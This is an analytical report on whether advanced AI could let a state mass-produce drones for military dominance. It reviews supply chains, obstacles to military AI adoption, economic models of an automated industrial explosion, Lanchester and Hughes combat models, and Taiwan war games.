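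China could therefore have weaker AI than the United States but a stronger supply of everything else. A lead in AI would be worth less to Washington if Beijing could respond by withholding motors. The United States and its allies have similar leverage over the most advanced chips used to run AI on board drones, because they still dominate that market. But buyers can evade export controls on those chips. Investigators have found Nvidia's Jetson processors in Russian drones, and Russia buys them through grey-market dealers.

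Russia's most prominent official figure is President Vladimir Putin's claim that the country's forces received more than 1.5 million drones in 2024. Outsiders can't check that total, which combines cheap quadcopters with long-range aircraft. Ukraine's military intelligence estimated in 2025 that Russia could make about 2,700 Shahed-type drones a month. Ukraine is not neutral, but it can count the drones that arrive and examine the wreckage.

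Ukraine's defence ministry said in March 2025 that it planned to buy about 4.5 million FPV drones that year. Ukrainian officials have also claimed that the country's factories could make far more with more funding. The 3.3 million drones that Ukraine launches each year are a better guide to its actual supply than planned purchases or spare capacity. That is about ten times the entire Drone Dominance order, though Ukraine has only a small fraction of America's wealth.

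### How much of the work machines do

Russia and Ukraine's reliance on cheap labour suggests that drone factories are still far from full automation. Kyiv Engineering Corps, a Ukrainian manufacturer, told Steckler that its average worker earns $500 a month, while comparable American workers earn about ten times as much. He says cheap labour is one of the main reasons Russia and Ukraine could expand production so quickly. Russia has even coerced young African women into assembling drones.

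In a large Ukrainian FPV plant, machines cut the carbon-fibre frames and place components on circuit boards. Workers then fit the motors, solder the wiring, attach the camera and radio, and test the drone. The batteries, and often the motors, have come from highly automated Chinese factories. Component manufacturing is therefore the most automated part of production, and it is also where the United States is weakest. Final assembly still needs many workers, partly because designs change too often to justify programming robots for each one.

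Firestorm Labs, a company in San Diego, has built a small drone factory in shipping containers that a military can move close to the fighting. Industrial 3D printers make the body of the drone from plastic powder. The company says two to four people can set the factory up, and estimates that it can produce about 17 drones a week. People still have to take out the printed parts, clean off the leftover powder, install the engine, battery and electronics, and check that everything works. The printers don't make the engine, battery or electronics, so the factory can't produce drones without a supply of these bought-in parts.

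Seventeen drones a week is about 880 a year, so a state would need more than 11,000 of these factories running without a break to make 10 million in a year. Firestorm built them instead to let a unit replace its losses or print a changed design without waiting for a shipment from home.

Divergent Technologies, near Los Angeles, has automated more of the process. Its software works out the shape of a structure from the loads it must carry, printers fuse metal powder into parts with lasers, and robot arms hold the parts in position and glue them together. Because the robots don't need the custom-made frames that a normal factory uses to hold each product's parts, the same equipment can switch from a car chassis to an airframe when somebody loads a new design. A very capable AI could make good use of such a factory, since it could redesign a drone in the morning and have the robots start on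 the new version that day.

But Divergent makes only a drone's structure. The engine, sensors, computer and explosives, which make up most of the drone, come from elsewhere. Technicians load powder into the printers, maintain the machines and inspect the parts. Laser printing is also slow and expensive. It makes sense for a missile body or a large aircraft, but a moulding press can make plastic frames for cheap quadcopters much faster.

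The largest new American plant is also planned around human workers. Anduril, a defence company that specialises in autonomous weapons, chose Ohio for the factory, called Arsenal-1, and the state announced that it would employ about 4,000 people. This suggests that Anduril does not expect to run the plant without workers, though its plans could change. The second of the four claims, that automated factories can multiply drones without human labour, has no working example so far. Machines do many of the separate steps, but no known plant turns raw materials into finished drones without human labour.

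### Eight barriers to military AI

Money and factories are only part of what slows a military down. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer now at the research institute GovAI, sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups: technology, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration into units, and human oversight of operations. He uses autonomous drones as his test case and draws on his own service and on interviews with officials, soldiers and manufacturers. This evidence is good for showing how delays happen, but it can't measure how many years each obstacle adds.

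The main technical problem is that small drones can't carry much. The best object-detection models that run on portable hardware perform roughly 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions, and models that can reason about a scene are still too slow for combat. Larger aircraft have room for better sensors and bigger computers. Steckler therefore thinks the United States may end up with many cheap drones that people control and far fewer expensive autonomous ones. Amodei's scenario requires autonomy in the cheap drones, or at least in millions of machines of some kind.

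Soldiers can also ignore equipment they are given. From 2014 the Army paired Apache helicopters with an ageing drone called the Shadow, which took a long time to launch and couldn't fly in weather that the helicopters could handle. Some units left their Shadows at home when they went to war. The Army still named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the pairing, and didn't end the pairing until 2025. Officers had career reasons to report success and few ways to report that the idea wasn't working.

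How much testing a weapon needs depends on the consequences of failure. Ukraine has cut its approval time for new uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks, because soldiers can throw away a cheap drone that fails. An autonomous weapon that could mistake its own side for the enemy would need more testing. The Pentagon has cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74 per cent, which may get weapons to units sooner, but commanders will be slower to trust them.

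Even working, tested drones need an organisation to run them. Units have to keep drones, helicopters and artillery shells out of each other's way, share out radio frequencies, and move and charge huge numbers of batteries. In Ukraine, the catapults that launch larger drones break after about twenty launches. With 10 million drones, such routine problems could occupy a large part of the army.

Steckler expects a major war to lower most of these barriers, as it did in Ukraine, but warns that by then it might be too late to build the supply chains. There are exceptions even in peacetime. LUCAS, the American copy of the Shahed, went from contract to combat in less than a year. The contract was for only $30 million, and the drone's maker, SpektreWorks, may have had as few as fifteen employees. The system can evidently move quickly for a simple drone with a proven design, but nobody has shown that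 it can do so for hundreds of thousands of drones, or for ones that choose their own targets.

Steckler's findings concern the AI of 2026 and may not all hold for very powerful AI. Such an AI could probably solve much of the technical problem, run many tests in simulation and handle the paperwork. It would have a harder time persuading Congress to close a shipyard, or a colonel to trust a machine he has never seen in combat. Steckler also studied only the United States. China's leaders don't need to win over a hostile legislature, though they have trouble with officers who report success whatever happens. The study still gives some support to Bauschard's complaint that Amodei skips the steps between better models and a stronger military. The United States had excellent AI in 2025 but delivered only hundreds of Replicator drones.

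### Rules on human judgement, and the dispute with Anthropic

Human oversight is the barrier that a government could remove fastest, since much of it consists of rules. Directive 3000.09, the main American policy, allows autonomous weapons but requires senior officials to review most of them before development and again before use in the field. It exempts some human-supervised defensive systems, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Because the directive is department policy, the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, although it must by law notify the defence committees of changes. Steckler calls it one of the few AI policies from the Biden years that the Trump administration has not rescinded. As of August 2026, the Pentagon was due to update it by September.

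In the war with Iran, AI greatly sped up the choice of targets, while people kept the authority to strike. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that image-recognition software had raised the number of targets the military could process from under 100 a day to 1,000. Adding Anthropic's model Claude to Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system, raised it to 5,000. American forces struck about 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or some 340 a day. They could process targets about fifteen times faster than they struck them, so something else must have limited the strikes, whether a shortage of aircraft, bombs or targets worth hitting, or the need for human approval. More drones would remove some of those limits, which would make human approval matter much more and increase the pressure to drop it.

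Claude's role in Maven also shows how narrow Anthropic's refusal was. The company objected to domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, but was willing to help the military find targets. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes. It thought the law and an elected government should decide how the military fights, and that a supplier should not have a veto. This view has some merit, since few people would want a missile company to choose which wars its missiles may be used in. But "lawful" doesn't rule out much for autonomous weapons, because the main rule is a directive that the Pentagon can change by itself.

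Anthropic sued after Hegseth declared it a supply chain risk. In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the designation. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation issued under a different law.

By then the Pentagon had other suppliers. Steckler writes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed contracts without the guardrails Anthropic had demanded, and that both faced criticism and resignations. OpenAI maintained that its agreement had its own protections. Google had given up its Project Maven contract in 2018 after thousands of employees protested, but in 2025 it dropped its ban on AI for weapons. One company's refusal can't stop a government from building autonomous weapons as long as other companies sell models that are about as good. If one company had a large lead, its refusal would hinder the government much more, and the government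 would have a much stronger reason to force it to cooperate.

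## Growth models: how fast automated factories could multiply drones

A drone can't build another drone, because it can't wind a motor or make a battery, and the machines that do those jobs are themselves made by other machines. Researchers who take the idea of drones building drones seriously have in mind a whole industry that would produce its own machine tools, power stations, lorries and robot workers, as well as drones and whatever else its owner wanted.

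An industry of automated factories could grow the way a population does, with each generation of factories building a larger one. Today the supply of workers prevents this, because a company that doubles its machines needs more people to run them, and no country can double its workforce in a year. If robots did the work, factories could build more robots as well as more machines. Nobody has built an industry like this, so researchers estimate how fast it would grow from data on industries that people run.

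### Two estimates from Forethought

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025) is a rough note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of very advanced AI. It divides the process into three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. A worker might wear a phone so that an AI can follow the job through its camera and microphone and give advice as they work, while other AIs plan whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold. They suggest that more productive workers could double output, better-run firms could triple it, and office workers who move into manual jobs once AI has taken over their own could double it again.

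The estimate of a tenfold gain without robots looks too high. Producing ten times as much would take far more machines and materials, which advice can't supply. The best firms also tend to employ the best workers, so the first two factors probably double-count some of the gain. Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, uses much smaller numbers in his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). In his data, an American plant at the 90th percentile produces about 50 per cent more than the average plant from the same inputs. He thinks AI could remove only about a third of such differences, mainly by improving management.

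In the second stage, robots replace the workers, and the factories as a group can reproduce themselves. In the third, very small machines build things from the atomic scale upwards, and the stock of machines might double in days or weeks. Davidson and Hadshar base that doubling time on animals. Fruit flies can double in number within days, and rats in about six weeks. This shows that physics allows something with a brain to copy itself quickly, but robots need chip factories to reproduce and animals don't. The second stage is the one that matters for drones, and Davidson and Hadshar estimate its starting speed in two ways.

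They first calculate how long American manufacturing takes to produce goods worth as much as its own buildings and machines. This doubling time is the value of that capital divided by the value that manufacturers add in a year. Their 2022 figures are 5.4 for capital and 2.6 for value added, which gives about 2.1 years. Their printed formula has the fraction upside down, but they divide in the right order.

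Both figures are printed in billions of dollars but must be in trillions. The National Association of Manufacturers' *Manufacturing Real GDP Grew in Q4 2022* (2023) puts manufacturing value added at $2.9 trillion a year at the end of 2022. Manufacturers also can't have owned just $5.4 billion of capital, since they spent $124 billion on new buildings that year, according to the FRED data series *Private fixed investment* from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The error doesn't affect the doubling time, because the units cancel out. Using $2.9 trillion instead of $2.6 trillion would shorten it only to 1.9 years.

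Davidson and Hadshar get from two years down to one by assuming that superhuman AI managers could make factories two to four times as productive. They also ignore the cost of labour, roughly half of the total, on the grounds that automated factories could run day and night. The one-year figure therefore depends heavily on the skill of AI managers that nobody has yet seen run a factory. The calculation also covers only what manufacturers own, but an industry that copied itself would have to copy its mines, railways and power stations too.

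Their other method starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. The robot could work three shifts instead of one, and with a very good AI it might get twice as much done per hour. It would then do $240,000 of work a year and pay for itself in five months.

But five months is the payback time for a robot that already has a factory to work in. Doubling the number of robots every five months would require building new factories at the same pace, and a factory now takes one or two years to build. The factory would also add much more to the price of each robot. Today's price includes a small charge for the factory, which the owner spreads over perhaps ten years. If the factory had to pay for itself within two years, that charge would be five times as high. A robot does $480,000 of work in two years, 4.8 times its price, which would roughly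 cover the increase. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen their estimate to between one and two years, then shorten it to about one year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's price today.

They trust this second method less than the first, and in one passage they put the initial doubling time at "a few years". Both methods support a figure of one to several years.

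Growth might then speed up, because products usually get cheaper as companies make more of them. Davidson and Hadshar expect, based on other industries, that the number of robots will double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. Suppose it takes three doublings. The first three would take a year each, the next three six months each, and the next three three months each. After five and a quarter years, there would be 512 times as many robots. If this pattern continued, the number would become infinite by the end of the sixth year, so shortages of energy, materials or something else would have to slow growth at some point.

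### Binder's input-output calculation

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) includes the mines and power stations. He uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was off by a couple of percentage points. Binder's tables cover 402 industries in 2017, and companion tables list each industry's equipment and buildings.

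In an economy that reinvests everything, the output of each good has to cover materials that other industries use up, replacements for worn-out equipment, and equipment for new factories. This gives the equation x = Ax + Dx + gBx, where x lists the output of every industry and g is the growth rate. A, D and B give the materials, replacements and equipment, respectively, that each industry needs per unit of output. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the highest g that all industries can sustain together. If steel output grew more slowly than everything else, machinery makers would soon run short of steel, so every industry has to grow at the same rate. The equation leaves out household consumption, which would be zero at the maximum growth rate.

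With robots in place of workers but no other change in production methods, Binder finds that output could double in about a year. In the first part of his technical series he adds the complications one at a time. His growth rates imply these doubling times:

| What the calculation includes | Plants keep their present hours | Plants run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
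| Plus the cost of robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Plus dearer mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Plus construction delays | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Plus household consumption | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

In Binder's model, a robot costs $30,000, replaces labour worth $30 an hour and works around the clock, so it pays for itself in six weeks. The economy still takes a year to double because the robots need machines to operate and buildings to work in. At the maximum growth rate, robots and data centres make up only about 2 per cent of output. Binder writes in his essay that even a tenfold increase in their cost would make no significant difference, but in his technical tables the doubling time at present hours rises from 1.2 to 2.1 years if robots cost ten times as much and AI workers need ten times the computing power.

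Binder estimates that an economy reinvesting half of its output doubles every 20 months. A finished drone doesn't produce anything, so drones come out of the other half, together with food and housing. A state therefore has to choose between drones now and factories that could make more drones later. If its factories can make 4 million drones a year and it builds drones from the start, it has 16 million after four years. If it instead doubles its factories every year for three years and then switches to drones, it makes 32 million in the fourth year alone. But it has to get through the first three years without any, and a state that feared an attack might not dare to wait.

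The early years would also be slow. Machinery makes up about 1 per cent of American output today but would make up 17 per cent in the fastest-growing mix, so the country would first have to build factories that make equipment for other factories. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity output doubles in about four years and again in roughly another two. Electricity output grows slowly because power stations need so much equipment, and nearly every other industry needs the power. The number of robots would rise from almost none to tens of millions within a few years.

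Binder also looks for ways to shorten the doubling time without new technology. Automated factories would need no offices or canteens, and their owners could choose cheap machines that wear out quickly. They could also return to older production methods, since a 1940s steel mill used more workers but less machinery per ton. He estimates that these changes could cut the doubling time to four to eight months if everything is reinvested. This estimate is much less certain, because he has to guess how cheap a machine can get before it stops working.

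All of these figures assume that AI can already do every job that a factory needs. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum, commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. This seems right, because the tables are good evidence that steel, concrete and electricity would allow an economy to double every year or two, but they don't show whether robots will be able to do jobs such as repairing a blast furnace.

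### From factories to drones

A country that makes 4 million drones a year, close to Ukraine's rate, would need eight doublings to reach a billion a year. That would take eight years at one doubling a year, or a little over 13 years at one every 20 months. If the first two doublings together took six years, as they do for electricity in Binder's model, and the rest took a year each, it would take 12 years.

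However, a state can expand one industry much faster than its whole economy by taking factories and workers from the others. The Pentagon pays about $3,000 for a small attack drone, so 10 million would cost $30 billion, or about 1 per cent of the value American manufacturers add in a year. Ten million drones at the Shahed's price of $35,000 would cost about an eighth of that value. A billion small drones a year would cost $3 trillion, slightly more than all of it. Prices would probably fall at such volumes, but the economy would still have to grow a lot before it could make that many.

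Human workers could build the army of 10 million drones that Amodei described, without self-copying factories, if a government were willing to pay. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that the world made about 16 million drones of all kinds in 2025 and that production has been doubling every 33 months. They imagine a huge surge in demand at the end of 2027, with human managers and workers still running production. They think that by the end of 2030, making 100 to 200 million drones a year would be achievable, 300 to 500 million would be ambitious, and a billion would be hard to reach, mainly because of a shortage of propellers.

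The growth models rely partly on wartime records. During the Second World War, the United States went from expanding its fighter production by 25 per cent a year to nearly tripling it every year. Their figures for drones show a much smaller increase, with growth in world production rising from 11 to 32 per cent a year since the invasion of Ukraine. Automated factories would be most useful for building an army of hundreds of millions or billions of drones, or for replacing enormous losses every month.

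### What a head start is worth

Suppose two states have the same industrial capacity, and each will double its output every D years once it automates. One starts L years before the other. After both have started, the leader has had L more years of growth, so its output stays 2^(L/D) times the follower's.

| Doubling time | Six-month lead | One-year lead | Two-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |
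| 12 months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 20 months | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |
| 4 years | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |

Binder mentions that a two-year lead brings a fourfold advantage if output doubles every year. If both states reinvest only half of their output, the advantage shrinks to 2.3 times. In the slow first years, when output takes about four years to double, the same lead brings an advantage of only 1.4 times. A leader would therefore gain little over its rival at first.

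The two states may start with different manufacturing capacities, and China already manufactures considerably more than the United States. If the follower starts with twice the leader's capacity, a two-year lead gives the leader 2 times the follower's capacity, instead of 4 times, when capacity doubles every year, and only 1.15 times when it doubles every 20 months.

The leader and the follower may also grow at different rates. A leader that reinvests half its output and doubles every 20 months could face a follower that reinvests everything and doubles every 12. If the follower starts two years late, the leader initially produces 2.3 times as much, but the follower catches up after three years. In the Forethought podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states might lose the race to AGI but win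 the industrial one. Such states can more easily hold down consumption to reinvest more, and China also builds faster. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new robot factory would take six to nine months to build in China if funding were unlimited, compared with two years or more in most Western countries.

If both states keep doubling at the same steady rate, the ratio between them stays the same. The ratio increases only if growth accelerates, a case that Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines. In this post, Davidson asks whether a country could gain Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage through growth alone, without attacking anyone. He models each country's output as a hyperbola, Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is its initial output, t is time and k sets the pace. Each country's yearly growth rate is k times its current output, so doubling its output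 doubles its growth rate.

If two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1, and k is 0.05, the larger initially grows at 10 per cent a year and the smaller at 5 per cent. After five years their outputs are 4 and 1.33, raising the ratio between them from 2 to 3. The ratio reaches 6 after eight years and 11 after nine. After ten years, the formula gives the larger country infinite output, while the smaller country's output has doubled.

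The smaller country follows the same growth curve, ten years behind. The lag stays at ten years, but the leader's doubling time keeps getting shorter, so the leader is ahead by more and more doublings. Nothing can grow to infinity, and a country that reached the limits of energy or technology would slow down, which would let others catch up. Davidson suggests that the leader might use its temporary lead to seize resources in space and make the lead permanent.

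### Trade, foreign chips and copying

The hyperbola assumes that each country grows on its own. Countries that trade grow as a bloc, and the largest bloc grows fastest. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world would outgrow it if all the other countries traded with each other but not with it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States and its allies together already have that much. He thinks the United States might also pass half without them, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar gain would take the American share to about 70 per cent. But Britain's rivals copied its methods, and by the early 20th century both the United States and Germany had overtaken it as manufacturers.

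A bloc might also have trouble staying together. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them can shut out the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later shut out the remaining 25, so anyone invited to join the 51 has reason to worry about being shut out later. He thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a single country could rely on its government to prevent a split.

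A country that suddenly stopped trading with the rest of the world would lose output, because no country makes advanced chips by itself. ASML, a Dutch company, supplies essential machines, and TSMC in Taiwan has much of the manufacturing knowledge. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut output to a third. Recovering would take about 1.6 doublings, or 19 months at one doubling a year, so a leader that suffered this loss when its rival didn't would lose most of a two-year lead. Davidson assumes that everyone would suffer equally, and he points out that a leader could also cut its ties gradually or use the threat to get a better trade deal. He considers the loss a small sacrifice for dominance if output eventually doubles every week, but it would be a large one at one doubling a year.

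Binder's calculation can't settle this because it assumes an economy without foreign trade, and so leaves out the Dutch machines and the Chinese motors and batteries that American drone makers depend on. One reader of his series objected that advanced chips might be the main obstacle to doubling everything else each year. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an economy needs, but that he hadn't looked into them in detail. Even a small input can limit production, though. Drone motors don't run without rare-earth magnets, which are also a tiny part of the economy.

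Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection. The leader has to discover each new technique, but followers can steal it, buy the product and take it apart, or learn from what the leader publishes. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades partly by adopting existing technology. If output doubles every year and copying reduces a two-year lead to six months, the leader's advantage falls from 4 times to 1.4 times.

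The leading country's own companies would speed the spread of its technology abroad. AI is worth most where there are factories and workers for it to direct, and most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. American AI companies would compete to sell their services to, say, German manufacturers, who would then build the new robots in Germany. Washington could forbid such sales, but that would cost the companies much of their revenue and might drive their customers to Chinese competitors. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the United States and its allies would most likely do this by extending their current export controls on AI chips.

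### Work that machines can't do

Some tasks may resist automation for a long time, and they could hold back everything else. Jones and Tonetti, two Stanford economists, build this into a growth model by treating every task as essential. In their model, total output stays finite even if output of some tasks is infinite, because the remaining tasks are "weak links" that limit it. For example, if people still had to certify the explosives, a drone factory with perfect robots could make armed drones no faster than its inspectors could approve them.

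Binder replies that people replaced by robots could move to the remaining tasks. If humans still had to do one task in 20, everyone could work on that one, and production could grow 20-fold before the economy ran out of people. He expects AI to have solved the last tasks by then. Twenty-fold growth is about 4.3 doublings, enough for a very large drone army but well short of eight doublings for the economy as a whole. If humans had to do one task in five, the limit would come after 2.3 doublings. The argument also assumes that displaced workers can do the remaining jobs, which may be untrue if those require the most skill.

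Machines may lag behind people longer in physical work than in mental work. According to Moravec's paradox, many tasks that are hard for people, such as arithmetic, are easy for computers, while things a small child can do, such as walking and grasping, are hard for them. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives an example of an economy with one mental task, one physical task and steadily growing computing power. AI takes over the mental task after about 11.5 years and the physical one after about 92. The example uses illustrative numbers, so these dates aren't a forecast, but they show how an economy could have superb AI for decades while people still did the factory work.

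Binder thinks physical automation will follow soon after mental automation. He argues that an AI that could do every job a person can do remotely would already have mastered real-time control and spatial reasoning, and that people have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines since the 1940s. Today's AI-driven robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, but these tasks are much simpler than installing a production line. Davidson and Hadshar also expect physical automation to come later than mental automation, because data on physical work is expensive to collect.

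### Why most economists expect no explosion

Davidson and Binder both acknowledge that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth much. Binder cites a Nobel laureate's well-known estimate that AI would add about 1 per cent to American output over a decade. He complains that such estimates hold AI's abilities roughly at their 2023 level. He thinks anyone who forecasts slow growth is in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and he accepts that they may be right.

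Some objections would apply even if machines did replace all workers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) argues that explosive growth depends on one fragile assumption. In a standard model of a fully automated economy, output equals AK^α, where K is the stock of machines (including robots and AI), A is the state of technology, and α measures how much output rises as machines are added. If α is exactly 1, doubling the machines doubles output, and growth continues at a steady rate. If α is even slightly below 1, growth eventually fades, and if it is above 1, output heads for infinity.

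How much this matters depends on the timescale. Suppose α is 0.9, the number of machines at first doubles every year, and the economy reinvests a constant share of its output. After eight doublings, the growth rate has fallen by a little over 40 per cent and the next doubling takes about 21 months, but there are already 256 times as many machines. With α at 0.7, the next doubling would take more than five years.

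There is also a fairly good argument that α is close to 1 for most of industry. A second factory with its own robots, mine and power station should produce as much as the first. Diminishing returns must come from something that nobody can copy, such as rich ore or a task that needs a human. Binder finds that poorer ores would slow growth only slightly, since mining is about 1 per cent of output. Oil is the exception, because cheap reserves would run out once the economy had grown severalfold, and switching to solar or nuclear power at today's costs would push the doubling time towards two years.

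The Foundation for American Innovation's critic also points out that new ideas are getting harder to find. Research in the United States becomes half as productive every 13 years. This is a serious problem for Davidson's accelerating growth, which needs a stream of better technology, but much less of one for Binder's steady doubling, which assumes no new ideas.

Another objection is that production has to end in something people want to buy. If owners spent all their income on more machines, the critic argues, supply would outrun demand and profits would collapse. This may well limit how many cars or kitchens a robot economy would make, but the objection is weaker for weapons, because a government in an arms race can keep buying them regardless of consumer demand.

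In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) concluded that explosive growth, which they define as about 30 per cent a year, is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour. At that rate output doubles in a little over two and a half years, so a two-year lead would mean about 1.7 times the output. They considered nine counterarguments, including regulation, production bottlenecks and slow automation, and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive. But they didn't think the evidence justified high confidence, and they left open how strongly governments would regulate and how much physical bottlenecks would slow production.

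## Combat models and war games: whether numbers would decide a war

Analysts use two simple models to estimate what a numerical advantage is worth in war. If faster factories gave one state four times as many drones as its rival, its advantage would be overwhelming under Lanchester's square law, but under Hughes's salvo equation the rival could cancel it with a slightly better defence.

### Lanchester's square law

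The British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out his model around the start of the First World War. He imagined two forces that fire at each other continuously, with everyone in range of everyone else. Each side then suffers losses in proportion to the number of enemies firing at it:

dx/dt = −by and dy/dt = −ax

Here x and y are the numbers left on each side, a is the rate at which one member of the first force destroys enemies, and b is the same rate for the second force. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that ax² − by² stays constant throughout the battle, so the first force wins if ax² starts out larger than by². Numbers count for more than quality because a force that doubles in size fires twice as many shots and spreads the enemy's fire over twice as many targets.

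If 2,000 drones fight 1,000 equally good ones to the finish, √(2,000² − 1,000²) of them survive, which is 1,732, or 87 per cent.

| Advantage in numbers | Share of the larger force that survives | How much better each drone on the smaller side must be for a draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 to 1 | 70 per cent | 2 times |
| 2 to 1 | 87 per cent | 4 times |
| 4 to 1 | 97 per cent | 16 times |

If output doubles every year, a six-month head start gives the advantage shown in the top row, and a two-year head start gives the one in the bottom row. In this model, even a short lead would win the war if both sides committed all their forces to a single battle.

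That condition is hard to meet. Most cheap drones fly only tens of kilometres, so 10 million of them could never all join the same fight, and a force that arrives in parts can lose to a smaller one. If 1,000 drones meet two groups of 700 one after the other, they beat both and have about 140 left. If the two groups arrive together, they win with about 980 left.

The square law also fits real battles poorly. In a 2004 paper, Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes compared several versions of Lanchester's equations with daily records from the battles of Kursk and the Ardennes. None of the basic versions fitted particularly well, and none did consistently better than the others. The law is useful for showing why concentrating forces helps, but it is a bad basis for predicting that a state with four times as many drones would lose 3 per cent of them.

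### Hughes's salvo equation

Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain, needed a different model for missile battles at sea. Ships fire missiles in salvos, and the ships under attack can shoot missiles down, which they generally can't do with shells. If A attackers fire α accurate shots each, and each of B defenders can stop y shots and takes w hits to destroy, then

defenders lost = (αA − yB) / w

The result can't be less than zero or more than B. Suppose 100 attackers fire two shots each at 50 defenders, and one hit destroys a defender. If each defender can stop three shots, the defenders stop 150 of the 200, and the other 50 are enough to destroy every defender. If each can stop four, they stop all 200 and lose none, despite being outnumbered two to one.

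The attackers can reverse this just as cheaply. With 125 launchers instead of 100, they fire 250 shots, 50 get through again, and all the defenders are destroyed. When a defence is close to its limit, a small improvement on either side has a large effect, so over time the side that can add capacity more cheaply has the advantage.

Firing first also matters far more than in Lanchester's model. Suppose two identical fleets have 50 ships each, and each ship fires four missiles, can stop two and sinks after one hit. The fleet that fires first sends 200 missiles, and 100 get through. That is twice as many as it needs to sink all 50 enemy ships, so none are left to fire back.

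In the equation, every defender stops the same number of shots, but real defences let some through even when they aren't saturated. A defence that stopped 99 per cent of 10 million drones would still let 100,000 through.

One-way drones can also attack only once. The winner of a Lanchester battle has most of its force left for the next one, but if it takes eight one-way drones to get a hit, an army of 10 million gets 1.25 million hits and then has no drones. It can keep fighting only if its factories replace drones as fast as it uses them.

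Davis (2025), a colonel in US Army special operations, applies both models to land warfare in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, published by the US Army War College. He classes attack drones as salvo weapons and argues that Hughes's equation applies wherever both sides can find and hit each other from a distance. There, a large formation attracts more drones than it can stop, so troops should spread out. He thinks Lanchester's law applies only after one side has suppressed the enemy's sensors and drones in an area. Troops should then gather quickly, take the objective and spread out again before the enemy recovers, because an infantry company that stays together after a successful attack may be destroyed.

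In one of Davis's examples, a drone operator who flies one drone at a time can attack an approaching tank six times before the tank's gun is in range. In another, a Javelin anti-tank missile costs as much as 130 small attack drones. Even if only one drone in ten succeeds, that is 13 successful attacks for the price of one missile.

He uses the models to explain a pattern but doesn't estimate their terms for any real unit, so the article can't show how many drones would break a given defence. His advice is consistent with what happened in Ukraine, though, where Russia responded to drones by advancing in small groups. He also questions the old rule, which he traces to Lanchester, that an attacker needs three times the defender's numbers. Under Lanchester's law, the larger force wins if both sides are equal in quality. Three to one is the break-even point only if a dug-in defender is worth nine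 attackers, and a drone that can fly into a trench reduces that advantage.

A drone army could keep its drones apart until the moment of attack, which suits Hughes's equation well. It would find it harder to disperse its launch sites, charging stations and depots, and the people or robots that load and repair the drones.

### War games over Taiwan

War games include geography, supplies and the enemy's decisions, which both models leave out. Most of the games about drones concern a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

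The most favourable results for drones come from simulations by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, some of them run with the US Air Force. TWZ's *Massive Drone Swarm Over Strait Decisive In Taiwan Conflict Wargames* (2022) reports a public talk by David Ochmanek of RAND, who described about 1,000 fast drones over the Taiwan Strait that share data and find Chinese ships and aircraft. Crewed fighters stay behind the drones and attack without turning on their own radars. The drones can look like F-35 fighters on radar, so Chinese crews have to fire expensive missiles at them.

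Ochmanek called such drones essential to winning. But they mostly acted as sensors and decoys for crewed aircraft, so the result is little evidence that an army of drones alone could win. The American side also won a 2020 Air Force game with a similar swarm, but its losses were so heavy that later reports called the victory "pyrrhic". Neither Ochmanek nor the Air Force said how many times they had run the games.

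The result also depends on the swarm working as RAND assumed. Some judges in one Air Force game doubted that it would, and asked who would command hundreds of drones. Ochmanek replied that software already directs 10,000 Uber drivers in Manhattan, but the comparison is weak because those drivers don't face jamming or gunfire. Jamming is a real weakness of swarms. RAND examined eight classes of radio and concluded, from analysis on paper, that drones no more than 10 kilometres apart could stay in contact even near powerful jammers. Short links between neighbouring drones are much harder to jam than a long link to a pilot.

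In a smaller exercise, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) asked three teams to plan the defence of American forces against six Chinese drone attacks scripted by its staff. The scenario began 42 days into a war, when both sides had used up most of their best missiles. The largest attack was an autonomous swarm of about 220 small drones.

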